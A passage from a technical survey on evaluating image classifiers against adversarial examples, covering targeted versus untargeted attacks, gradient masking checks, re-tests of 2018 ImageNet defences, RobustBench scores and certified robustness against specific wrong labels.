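| Start from ten or more random points | The success rate hardly changes |
| Raise the perturbation budget | The success rate rises, and eventually reaches 100% |
| Run an attack without gradients | It fools almost no input that the gradient attack left correct |
| Transfer images from a similar network | They succeed less often than the white-box attack |
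| Try 10,000 random perturbations per input | They succeed less often than the white-box attack |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually stop improving within 100 to 1,000 steps, though the attack on one defence needed a million. Attacks without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries. A targeted attack usually needs more steps than an untargeted one, so an evaluator should check separately that each has run for enough steps.

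Testing at a very large budget can reveal a failed attack. If the attacker may change each colour value by half its range, they can turn every photograph into the same grey square, and no network can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence in which many two-way classifiers vote on the label. Its developers had reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at that budget, where guessing would give 10%, so the reported attack must have failed. Tramèr and colleagues removed some calculations that made the gradients unreliable, ran a multi-targeted attack, and cut accuracy to 5% at a budget of only about 8/255.

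The same check works for a target hit rate. With no limit on the change, the attacker can replace the dog with a real photograph of a frog, so the hit rate should approach 100%. If it levels off at 30%, the attack is faulty.

Testing several budgets also guards against choosing one that makes a defence look better than it is. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the usual per-pixel budget, all ten ImageNet defences they ranked rose or fell by at least two places.

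An attack that doesn't use gradients should do worse than one that does. On one CIFAR-10 defence in the AutoAttack tests, targeted Auto-PGD left 32.34% of images correctly classified, but Square Attack, which is gradient-free, left only 20.44%. FAB, which uses gradients, left 79.28%, the same as the clean accuracy. These results are strong evidence of gradient masking. The check is less useful for defences that add randomness, because current gradient-free attacks do badly against them. For these defences, the evaluator can fix the random choice, confirm that the attack succeeds, and then gradually restore the randomness.

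It also helps to run the same code on the network with the defence removed. Lindqvist should have looked for a bug after getting 84.0% on an undefended network.

### Inputs that only a targeted run can fool

Comparing targeted and untargeted results is a check that applies especially to partial robustness, where evaluators usually have both. Suppose an untargeted attack fails to make the network misclassify a photograph of a dog, but a targeted attack with the same budget changes the label, even if not to the one the attacker chose. The untargeted attack is too weak, because it missed an allowed image that the network gets wrong. The defence cannot explain this failure, since both attacks searched the same set of allowed changes on the same network. The opposite case, in which only the untargeted attack fools the network, is normal.

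Averages can hide the problem. In the invented results table for 1,000 images, the averages looked unremarkable, and it took an image-by-image comparison to find the 20 images on which only the targeted attack had fooled the model.

Those 20 also give a rough idea of how much the untargeted attack missed. Excluding the 100 images that the network got wrong from the start, the targeted attack caused 180 errors, and the untargeted attack missed 20 of those, or 11%. If it missed the same share of all the images on which the network can be fooled, its 500 errors imply about 560 such images, and robust accuracy would be about 34%. The true figure may well be lower, because images that are hard for one attack are often hard for the other, and both will have missed some of the same ones.

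When the targeted runs give a lower accuracy than the untargeted attack, the averages alone are enough to establish that the untargeted attack missed some images that a targeted run fooled. In the AutoAttack comparison with the largest gap, the untargeted attack left 48.41% of images correct and the targeted runs left 35.93%, so at least 12.48% of the test images were fooled only by a targeted run. An evaluator who finds such images should first try more steps, more restarts and another loss. If the gap remains, the pooled result is the better estimate of robust accuracy.

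### Defences that trap the search

Some defences exploit the way an attack searches. Lindqvist's Target Training gives a ten-label network twenty labels, two for each class, such as dog-1 and dog-2. The network trains on every photograph twice, once with each label. In use, a final layer adds the two probabilities, so either label counts as "dog". An attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a different label can then stop almost at once, with an image the network still classifies as "dog", because the original photograph is already about as close to dog-2 as to dog-1.

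Under two attacks on CIFAR-10 that look for the smallest change, the defended network still classified 84.8% and 86.6% of the images correctly, compared with 86.7% on clean images. The attacks had in effect returned the original photographs. PGD, which does not look for the smallest change, reduced accuracy to 7.1%, even though Lindqvist had trained that version of the network on PGD examples. Lindqvist attributes the failure to the network's small size.

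Lindqvist also tried to adapt the attacks to the defence by building the altered images on the network without its final layer. But without that layer, dog-2 counts as a wrong label, so the attack pushes images of dogs towards it, as the defence intends. PGD used this way left 76.3% of the images correctly classified, the same as that version's accuracy on unaltered images.

Lindqvist's transfer test points to the same weakness. With the high-confidence Carlini and Wagner attack, the defended network was 35.8% accurate on images built using an undefended network, but 76.4% accurate when the attacker had full access to the defended network (a white-box attack). An attacker who knows more should not do worse, so the white-box attack must have failed to find many of the network's errors.

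A newer family of defences uses extra labels in a similar way. The network has a dummy label, y + K, for each real label y. The developer trains the network to put attacked images of dogs, for example, in the dummy class for dogs, and the system translates that label back to "dog". Ordinary attacks lower the logit for dog, which pushes the image into the dummy class.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, count an attack as successful only if some other real or dummy label beats both z_y and z_(y+K). Their loss pushes both logits down:

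L = α · CE(y) + (1 − α) · CE(y + K), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_(y+K))))

CE is the cross-entropy for the given label, computed on rescaled logits. The attack mostly works to lower whichever logit is higher, the real label's or the dummy label's, and c sets how sharply it switches between them.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack left the leading defence of this type 58.61% accurate. The new attack reduced that to 32.01% with 100 steps, and a version that also aims at chosen labels reduced it to 29.52% with 1,000. The new attack did better than the whole of AutoAttack after only three steps. AutoAttack's targeted runs probably failed because their loss compares the target only with the true label, and the target can overtake the true label while the dummy label still has the highest logit.

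### A test sequence

An evaluator could test a defence in this order, keeping the budget the same until the last step.

1. Write down the attacker's goal, the budget and the errors that count. Save the network's label and logits for every unaltered input.
2. Run the attacks on an undefended copy of the network. If a targeted attack cannot hit most random targets there with a generous budget, fix the code before going further.
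3. Work out how the defence could mislead a search, and change the loss to match. If it has extra labels, give no credit for a label that the system will translate back to the correct one. If it is random, average the gradient over several random choices.
4. Run an untargeted attack for 100 steps, starting with cross-entropy and switching to DLR. Keep doubling the steps and adding random starts until accuracy stops falling, and then run AutoAttack.
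5. Run targeted attacks and count every error. With about ten labels, aim at all the wrong ones. With hundreds or more, aim at the nine with the highest logits, and then try a longer list on the inputs that are still correct.
6. To test a claim about chosen labels, run a separate attack with the targeted margin. Aim at the labels named in the threat model, and record target hits and other errors separately.
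7. Compare the runs input by input. If a targeted run fooled an input that the untargeted attack left correct, strengthen the untargeted attack and repeat the comparison.
8. On the inputs that are still correct, try a gradient-free attack, images transferred from the most similar network available, and random noise. If any of these succeeds more than occasionally, look for masked gradients and return to step 3.
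9. Repeat the strongest attacks at smaller and larger budgets, up to one that allows any change at all. Plot the error rate and the target hit rate against the budget, and use the worst result for each input to calculate robust accuracy.

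## ImageNet defences that were judged on random targets

In 2018, two well-known ImageNet defences were tested against white-box attacks only with attacks aimed at a randomly chosen label. This practice came from researchers who were trying to break defences. A random target makes the attack harder, so it is a lenient test of a defence. Later tests found that one of the two defences had almost no robustness to targeted or untargeted attacks, while the other was partially robust. Current networks score much higher than either.

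### How the test spread

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, they ran untargeted attacks on the whole test set. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 photographs, each with a random target label, and reported how often the model gave that label as well as its accuracy.

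They chose random targets because it is harder for an attacker to produce a chosen label than any wrong label, and because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not be a meaningful error. The published paper adds that it is harder for a defender to show robustness to untargeted attacks than to targeted ones.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) cited the argument about similar classes and used only targeted attacks on ImageNet, for both testing and training. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) did the same in its white-box tests and training. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) objected that the recommendation to use targeted attacks was meant for evaluating attacks, not for adversarial training or for showing that a defence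 is secure. Athalye had co-written the original recommendation.

Both defence papers reported accuracy under targeted attack, which, unlike a target hit rate, counts a near miss as an error. The test therefore counted the errors that the developers considered meaningless, but the attack was not designed to cause them.

### Adversarial logit pairing

When Kannan and colleagues began, no defence had worked on ImageNet against strong white-box attacks, which caused errors on about 99% of photographs. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that a photograph of a cat and its attacked copy both belong to the class "cat", but not that they show the same cat. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty when the logits for the two versions differ. The developer minimises

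J + λ · average over i of ‖z(x_i) − z(x'_i)‖²

Here J is the usual classification loss on a batch of clean and attacked photographs, z(x) is the list of logits for photograph x, x' is the attacked copy, and λ is the penalty's weight. Kannan and colleagues expected the penalty to make the logits depend on meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears, rather than details that an attacker can change. Training took about six days on 53 graphics processors.

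They tested the network with several attacks at budgets of up to 16/255, aimed at a random label or at the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. Under the most damaging attack, the network was 27.9% accurate, compared with 3.9% for a network with adversarial training but no pairing and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. Clean accuracy was 72%.

The attacks took at most ten steps, and each step moved a pixel by at most 2/255. This is too little movement for PGD to search the whole 16/255 budget. PGD starts from a random point, so a pixel may begin 16/255 below its original value. Ten steps can raise it by only 20/255, which leaves it 12/255 short of the upper limit.

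### The re-test

Engstrom and colleagues attacked a network that its developers had released. Using the developers' evaluation code, they found that raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 significantly lowered accuracy. They then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. With random targets and a budget of 16/255, the attack produced the target label for 98.6% of the photographs and left 0.6% correctly classified. The remaining 0.8% received some other wrong label. An untargeted attack left 0.1% correctly classified.

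This network failed the random-target test once the attack ran for long enough, so it was not even partially robust. At this budget, its accuracy was roughly zero, about the same as an undefended network's. Plots of the loss around individual photographs suggest why short attacks were less effective. The loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an undefended network's, and lower close to the original photograph, so gradient descent needed more steps.

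The developers acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said that different, unreleased models had produced the figures in their paper, so the re-test does not directly refute the 27.9%. Dong and colleagues' 2019 benchmark fits the developers' account, because the logit pairing network it tested had a clean accuracy of 49.0%, far below the 72% in the original paper. But a ten-step attack is also poor evidence that the unreleased models were robust.

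Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) pointed out another difference in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. The re-tested network had learned to classify only from clean photographs, and attacked copies were used only in the pairing penalty, whereas Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended training on an equal mix of clean and attacked photographs.

Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained several versions on Tiny ImageNet and tested a network that the developers had released for that dataset. They attacked 1,000 photographs with random targets at 16/255. The last two columns of the table give accuracy under a short attack and a long one.

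| Training | Clean | 10 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released network, with pairing | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Half attacked photographs | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half attacked, with pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| All attacked photographs | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| All attacked, with pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The released network did best under the short attack and worst under the long one. When half the training photographs were attacked, pairing raised accuracy under the long attack by 4.1 percentage points, compared with the 24 points the original paper reported on full ImageNet. When all the training photographs were attacked, pairing added only 0.2 points, or two photographs, and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gain was real robustness or pairing had only made errors harder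 to find.

The networks in the table that trained on attacked photographs used attacks aimed at the least likely label. Adversarial training usually uses attacks that maximise the loss on the true label. An attack aimed at one distant label may not produce the errors that are easiest to cause, and the network then isn't trained to resist them.

Training with untargeted attacks sometimes gave better protection, even against random targets. When half the training photographs were attacked, it raised accuracy under the long attack from 9.4% to 17.9% without pairing, and from 13.5% to 20.1% with pairing. When all the photographs were attacked and pairing wasn't used, it lowered accuracy from 16.3% to 12.5%. The network that scored 12.5% was only 19.6% accurate on clean photographs, so its training had probably gone badly.

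### Feature denoising

Xie and colleagues started from an observation about feature maps, the grids of numbers that a network's layers produce to record where in the picture the network has detected a pattern. A clean photograph activates these maps mostly around the object, but an attacked copy also activates them in places that contain nothing relevant, even though its pixels have hardly changed.

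The defence adds blocks that try to remove this noise. In the best version, each block replaces the features at position i with a weighted average over all positions j in the map:

y_i = (1/C) · Σ_j w(x_i, x_j) · x_j

x_j stands for the features at position j, the weight w depends on the features at both positions, and C scales the weights to sum to 1. Averaging can also remove useful detail, so the block passes the result through a small learned layer and adds it to the original features. Xie and colleagues put four of these blocks into a ResNet-152 and trained the whole network only on photographs attacked with 30 steps of targeted PGD at 16/255.

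They tested it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with random targets, at the same budget. Accuracy was 65.3% on clean images and fell to 55.7% after 10 steps of PGD, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000. Accuracy fell little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so running the same attack for longer would probably not have changed the result much.

Most of this robustness came from adversarial training, which used a much longer attack than Kannan and colleagues had used to test their defence. The blocks contributed only a small part. Without them, the same network was 52.5% accurate after 10 attack steps and 39.2% after 2,000, about three points lower in each case, and its clean accuracy was also three points lower.

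One of the design experiments again shows that a short attack can understate the effect of a design change. Removing the small learned layer from the blocks lowered accuracy by 3.6 points under a 10-step attack but by 8.7 points under a 100-step attack.

The defence also did well against attackers with no access to it. A version of it won a 2018 contest that allowed attackers a budget of 32/255, twice the budget used in its training. A photograph counted as correct only if the network correctly classified the altered copies from all 48 attackers. The winner scored 50.6% and the runner-up about 41%. Under the same rule, the winner of the 2017 contest scored 0.04% against the five best attacks of that year.

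### An untargeted attack on the same network

In 2019, researchers began to move away from random targets. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on untargeted attacks, and believed they were the first to do so successfully. Their method uses the gradient from each training step to update both the network and the attack, so training took only two days on four graphics processors, whereas Xie and colleagues had used 128 processors.

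Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, then attacked feature denoising networks with both goals. They used the first 1,000 photographs of the test set, with 200 steps and 20 random starts, and counted an attack successful if any start succeeded. The table also includes ordinary adversarial training and their own method, local linearity.

| Budget and defence | Clean accuracy | Correct under untargeted attack | Target hits |
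|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255, adversarial training | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255, feature denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255, local linearity | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255, adversarial training | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255, feature denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 16/255, local linearity | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

For the two feature denoising rows, Qin and colleagues tested the published network at 16/255 but their own re-creation of it at 4/255, so the rows do not show how a single network responds to a larger budget.

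At 4/255, the re-created network was partially robust. The attacker got the chosen label on only four of the 1,000 photographs, but an untargeted attack left 61.1% misclassified. The network already misclassified 30.3% without any attack, so the attack added 30.8 points, fooling the network on 44% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly. The network also had some robustness to untargeted attacks, since it still classified 38.9% correctly, whereas an undefended ImageNet network typically falls to zero at this budget.

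At 16/255, the published network's accuracy was 42.6% in the random-target test by Xie and colleagues and 7.5% under the untargeted attack. The tests used different samples and versions of PGD, but clean accuracy was similar in both, so the choice of photographs cannot explain the 35-point gap. The attacker's goal probably explains most of it. The 42.6% figure overestimates the network's robust accuracy by a factor of at least five.

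Even so, this network resisted chosen labels better than the released logit pairing network. With random targets and the same budget of 16/255, the attacker hit the target 38.0% of the time against this network and 98.6% of the time against the logit pairing network. That rate is still too high to call this network partially robust at 16/255.

The hit rates also give a rough idea of how many labels an attacker could reach. Solving the formula for an ideal attacker's hit rate, p = e · m / (K − 1), for m gives the average number of wrong labels within reach of each vulnerable photograph. If e includes the photographs that were wrong from the start,

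at 4/255: m = 0.004 × 999 / 0.611 ≈ 7

at 16/255: m = 0.38 × 999 / 0.925 ≈ 410

On average, an attacker could reach about seven wrong labels for a vulnerable photograph at 4/255 and about 410 at 16/255. The estimate of seven is based on four successful targeted attacks, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 17. Both estimates may be too low because the targeted attack compared the target only with the true label. An attack that used the targeted margin might have succeeded more often.

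### What the linearity experiments add

Qin and colleagues developed their own method because adversarial training with short attacks can produce a jagged loss surface, on which short attacks fail and longer ones succeed. They measure how far the loss ℓ departs from a straight line within the budget:

γ = max over δ within ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x) |

Training adds two terms to the loss: a multiple of γ and a penalty on |δ · ∇ℓ(x)|, where δ is the change to the image that maximises γ. The penalised quantity is the size of the change in loss that the gradient predicts for δ. If both terms are small, no allowed change to the image can raise the loss by much. At 4/255 on ImageNet, finding δ took two gradient steps per training photograph, compared with 30 for ordinary adversarial training, and total training time fell from 36 hours to 7.

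In the 4/255 rows of the table, this network was eight points more accurate than the feature denoising network under untargeted attack, yet both had a hit rate of 0.4%. Random targets were so hard to reach at this budget that the targeted test could not distinguish between the two defences.

The two measures can rank defences differently. Without the second penalty, the linearity network was 41.3% accurate under untargeted attack, slightly better than adversarial training at 39.7%. But its hit rate was 1.9%, almost four times the 0.5% for adversarial training. With 1,000 photographs, the difference in accuracy is within sampling error, but the difference in hits, 19 against 5, probably is not.

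On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues also ran a multi-targeted attack. Networks adversarially trained with one or two PGD steps fell to 0% accuracy at 8/255, while a network trained with the linearity penalty and two steps kept 44.5%. Among larger networks, the linearity network was 52.81% accurate under this attack and the adversarially trained one 49.79%. Under an ordinary untargeted attack, the adversarially trained network had scored slightly higher, at 55.26% against 54.95%.

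They did not run the multi-targeted attack on ImageNet, because trying 1,000 labels could take several days even on 50 graphics processors. The untargeted accuracies in the ImageNet table may therefore be a few points too high, particularly for adversarial training.

### Whether 16/255 is a fair budget

Qin and colleagues speculated that 16/255, which had become the normal budget for attacks on ImageNet, was too large. An adversarial change is supposed to be too small for a person to notice, but when they attacked their own network on a photograph of a bobsled, the altered copies lost the kerb beside the track and gained faint shapes on the white background. They called for a debate about what robustness on ImageNet should mean.

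If an attack adds visible parts of another object, a wrong label may partly reflect what is now in the picture, and an accuracy of 7.5% would then overstate the network's faults. But the published examples all come from a single photograph, and nobody asked a group of people to label the altered copies. A person who still sees a bobsled would call the label "tench" (a fish) a mistake. This possibility also does little to explain the gap between 42.6% and 7.5%, since both attacks had the same budget.

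Dong and colleagues tested 16 defences, including logit pairing and feature denoising, with both targeted and untargeted attacks, and plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps. The ranking of the defences could change with either one, so they concluded that a comparison at one setting is not enough to show that one defence is more robust than another.

### ImageNet scores in 2026

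*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the main public ranking. It now uses a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and counts any wrong label as an error. It tests each network with AutoAttack and publishes the networks with their scores. Its website labels the CIFAR-10 ranking "untargeted attack", although AutoAttack includes targeted runs.

In May 2026, the best ImageNet network on the list was a Swin-L, a large transformer, trained with a method called MIMIR. It had a clean accuracy of 78.62% and a robust accuracy of 59.68%. Another Swin-L came second with 59.56%, a difference of six photographs in a test set of 5,000. A ResNet-50 with no defence had a clean accuracy of 76.52% and a robust accuracy of 0%. None of the ImageNet networks on the list came from a paper later than 2024.

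AutoAttack fooled the top network on 24% of the photographs that the network had classified correctly before the attack. In 2019, an attack that was probably weaker fooled the re-created feature denoising network on 44% of such photographs. The newer network is also a different type, so better training methods may not explain all of the improvement.

Croce and colleagues accept onto the list only networks that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation while classifying, because defences that break these rules often just make attacks harder to run. They also invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks, since AutoAttack may overestimate the robustness of some networks.

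The list has no column for target hits, so it can't be used to tell how well the best networks resist chosen labels. If AutoAttack found every possible error, the top network's hit rate could be at most 40.32%, the share of photographs it misclassifies under attack. For random targets, the rate is probably far lower, since the weaker networks of 2019 had hit rates of about 0.5% at the same budget.

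## Guarantees against particular wrong labels

A low target hit rate shows only that particular attacks failed. A verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs, can sometimes prove that no allowed change to the input will produce a given label. Developers can also make partial robustness a design goal by training a network so that these proofs succeed for the wrong labels they most want to avoid.

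### One bound for each wrong label

For a photograph with true label y, let m_k be the smallest lead that y has over a wrong label k anywhere within the budget:

m_k = min over x' within ε of [ z_y(x') − z_k(x') ]

If m_k is positive, y always scores higher than k, so the network cannot output k. A full certificate requires a positive m_k for every wrong label, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) states. Computing m_k exactly can take time exponential in the size of the network, so many verifiers compute a lower bound instead. A positive bound proves that the network cannot output k, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the attacker may be able to produce k or the bound may just be loose.

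Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to get such bounds. The verifier replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take, works out the range of every number in the next layer, and continues until it has a range for each logit. The table gives invented ranges for the photograph of a dog, on a network with four labels. The last column is dog's lowest possible logit minus each wrong label's highest.

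| Label | Logit on the original | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Bound on dog's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 7.0 | 5.2 | 8.6 | – |
| Cat | 5.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 | −1.2 |
| Horse | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| Frog | 1.0 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

The full certificate fails because the bounds can't rule out "cat", but they still rule out "horse" and "frog". The network will therefore output "dog" or "cat" under any attack within the budget.

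The network may still be fully robust here. The lowest "dog" logit and the highest "cat" logit may come from different altered images, so a verifier that directly bounds the difference between the two logits might show that the "dog" logit is always higher. If an attack instead finds an allowed image that the network labels "cat", the two results together prove partial robustness for this photograph.

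Training a network so that it can be certified against every wrong label still sacrifices considerable accuracy. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained networks on a mixture of attacked images and interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they certified 65.08% of the test photographs against every wrong label, and AutoAttack left 68.39% correct, so the network's robust accuracy lies between those figures. At 8/255, they certified only 35.84%, and clean accuracy was 53.69%. An ordinary adversarially trained network of the same design had a clean accuracy of 73.55% and did better under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten photographs within 1,000 seconds. A developer who needs guarantees against only some wrong labels may be able to give up less accuracy.

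### DeepSafe and regions that are safe for one label

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) calls a network targeted-robust in a region if it never assigns the target label to an input in that region. The paper's example is a self-driving car that reads traffic lights. The car must never confuse red and green, but mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable.

They build the regions from inputs whose labels they know. A clustering program groups similar inputs and keeps splitting the groups until each contains only one label, l. The region is then every point within a distance r of the group's centre, where r is the average distance of its members. For each wrong label t, a verifier called Reluplex searches for a point x that satisfies

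distance(x, centre) ≤ r and score(x, t) ≥ score(x, l)

If no such point exists, the region is safe for t. If the verifier proves this for every wrong label, the region is completely safe. Such a proof covers a whole neighbourhood of inputs, but it assumes that l is the correct label for every point in it.

Gopinath and colleagues tested a network from ACAS Xu, a system that gives drones one of five instructions for avoiding a collision. They gave the verifier Reluplex 12 hours for each of the 40 densest regions. It proved 18 regions safe for every label and nine safe for some labels, but ran out of time on the remaining labels in those nine. It found counterexamples in six regions and reached no result on three, which leaves four of the 40 unaccounted for. The network might also have been safe for the labels Reluplex didn't finish checking, so the nine partial results are not evidence of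 partial robustness.

The proofs also cover only part of each region. The clusters use Euclidean distance, which Reluplex cannot handle, so the researchers checked a smaller region in which the absolute differences add up to at most r. With five inputs, as here, this smaller region has only about 5% of the original's volume.

Results on handwritten digits were much worse. In ten regions with nine wrong labels each, Reluplex found counterexamples for 88 of the 90 pairs of region and label. In both exceptions, the wrong label was the one that scored lowest at the region's centre. A counterexample shows only that the wrong label scores higher than the correct one, so the network may not output the wrong label in all 88 cases.

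### Training for chosen pairs

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, build the choice of labels into training. They start from a cost matrix and minimise

clean loss + α · Σ over protected classes of the class average of log( 1 + Σ over k of c(y, k) · e^(−J_k) )

Here J_k is the verifier's lower bound on m_k, c(y, k) is the cost of misclassifying y as k, and α sets the weight of robustness relative to clean accuracy. With a single protected label of cost 1, the logarithm is 1.31 if J_k is −1 and 0.05 if J_k is 3. A pair with a cost of zero drops out of the sum, so training does nothing to raise its bound.

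They compared these networks with one trained for robustness against all errors. The table shows some results for handwritten digits (MNIST) at a budget of 51/255 and for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Certified error is the share of relevant images for which the verifier could not rule out every protected error. The comparison network's clean error was 3.39% on MNIST and 31.80% on CIFAR-10.

| Protected errors | Certified error before | Certified error after | Clean error after |
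|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.00% |
| Digits: 8 read as anything else | 22.28% | 5.75% | 3.37% |
| Digits: the ten most vulnerable pairs | 11.14% | 7.02% | 3.34% |
| CIFAR-10: frog read as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 27.88% |
| CIFAR-10: cat read as plane | 9.30% | 2.60% | 28.63% |
| CIFAR-10: dog read as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% | 30.69% |
| CIFAR-10: any animal read as a vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% | 26.65% |

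The gains were generally largest when the list of protected errors was short. Clean error fell in every row, although it rose slightly in a few other tests on digits. Zhang and Evans argue that training against all errors uses up much of a network's capacity on errors that do not matter. The network therefore loses robustness mainly on the unprotected pairs. In the network that protects frogs from the label "bird", the other 89 pairs have no weight in the robustness term.

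Assigning costs to errors on clean images does not have the same effect. In another test on digits, the cost of reading a digit as a larger one was the square of the difference. Ordinary cost-sensitive training cut the average cost on clean images from 0.054 to 0.016, but the certified cost under attack stayed at 85.2. Training for robustness against all errors reduced the certified cost to 1.98, and adding the cost matrix to that training reduced it to 0.92.

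In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) specify which groups of labels must stay a margin apart and which may lie close together. They certified more images this way than under the standard requirement.

### A separate radius for each label

The method of Zhang and Evans works only on small networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, whose paper appeared at a conference in 2025, extended the idea to larger ones by using randomised smoothing. If p_k is the share of an image's noisy copies that get label k, and σ is the size of the noise, no change smaller than

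r_k = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_y) − Φ⁻¹(p_k) ]

can make the smoothed network output k. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and r_k is a Euclidean distance.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the shares are 70% for dog, 25% for cat, 4% for horse and 1% for frog. The radius is then 0.30 for cat, 0.57 for horse and 0.71 for frog. The standard certificate uses the smallest of these, 0.30. At a budget of 0.5, the standard certificate fails, but an attacker still cannot make the classifier output "horse" or "frog". In practice, the evaluator estimates the shares from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

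On CIFAR-10, Xin and colleagues tried to stop attackers from getting cats classified as dogs. At an attack budget of 0.5, four general training methods certified 50.4% to 58.0% of cat photographs against this error, while the new method certified 92.4%. The new method's overall clean accuracy was 67.3%, slightly higher than that of any of the four. At a budget of 0.25, it certified about as many cats as Zhang and Evans's method (93.5% compared with 92.4%) and had higher overall accuracy (80.9% compared with 61.2%).

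These gains can harm other classes. A network that protected cats from every wrong label had a clean error of 11.1% on cats, compared with 40.1% for a general smoothing method. But it labelled 44.3% of unaltered dog photographs "cat", up from 13.6%. Part of the protection evidently came from predicting "cat" more often. Overall clean error still fell, so the harm is visible only in the results for individual classes.

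Putting more weight on robustness eventually lowers overall accuracy as well. Raising the weights on the robustness terms from 1 to 6 increased the certified share of cats from 22% to 81% but reduced overall accuracy from 69% to 58%.

The method also runs on full ImageNet. For street signs, it certified 84% of the photographs against every wrong label, compared with at most 70% for the general methods. Its overall accuracy was 53.4%, however, below the others' 54.4% to 58.5%. On photographs of skin lesions, where calling a malignant lesion benign counted as ten times worse than the reverse error, the certified share was 34.4%, compared with 21.1% for the best general method. But the network still missed 58.7% of malignant lesions in unaltered photographs, so its protection against attacks would be of limited use to patients.

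### Configurable defences without proof

Other developers protect chosen pairs but rely on attacks to show that the protection works. Luo, Li and colleagues (2018), in *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks*, combine adversarial training with an extra penalty:

Σ over k of M(y, k) · (p_k − p_y)

Now p_k is the probability that the network assigns to label k, and M(y, k) is a weight that the developer can set for each pair of labels. The algorithm starts with the most harmful error, raises its weight until clean accuracy falls below a set limit, and then moves on to the next error.

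Tests of the defence used PGD, an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, and the Carlini and Wagner attack, all aimed at chosen labels. In a test on road signs that gave most weight to errors on stop signs, accuracy under targeted PGD was 63.8% with ordinary adversarial training and 84.8% with the defence. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, it rose from 53.1% to 76.8%. Clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

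These results are for 2018 attacks and are weaker evidence than a certificate. The Carlini and Wagner attack is usually strong, so an accuracy of 76.8% against it may mean that the attack had a tight limit or was not working well. The researchers also trained some versions on examples from the same three attacks they used for testing. An attacker who knew about the extra penalty could adapt to it.

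Their main score on CIFAR-10 is also a poor measure of accuracy on unprotected labels. It is a weighted average in which six of the 90 pairs carry 80% of the weight. If accuracy on the other 84 fell by 20 points, the score would drop by only four.

### Labels, budgets and inputs outside the guarantee

Proving that an attacker can't cause one wrong label doesn't rule out the others. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign for which the easiest wrong label to cause is "no passing" and the most dangerous is "60 kph". The paper's tool, ViTaX, focuses on the dangerous label. It ranks the pixels by their influence on that label's score and finds how far down the list it can go while still proving that "stop" scores higher than "60 kph". The proof doesn't cover attacks that change the label to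 "no passing".

ViTaX's proofs also don't cover an attacker who changes pixels outside the proof's list. On handwritten digits, the list included an average of about 121 of the 784 pixels. Whenever it leaves out part of the image, adding the next pixel makes the proof fail. ViTaX can therefore show which small changes are safe, but most attacks described so far can alter the entire image.

The guarantee also depends on the budget. In the smoothing example, raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.6 removes the guarantee against "horse" and leaves only the one against "frog". Each certificate applies to a particular input or region, so certifying 92.4% of test photographs does not guarantee anything about the next one. The true label is also unknown when a camera is in use. The verifier can prove that the network's current answer will not change to "60 kph", but this does not help if the network has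 already misread the sign.

Rounding can also invalidate a guarantee. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, whose weights are exact real numbers, from the network that a computer runs with floating-point arithmetic. A proof about the theoretical network may not hold for the one the computer runs, particularly if the bound is barely above zero.

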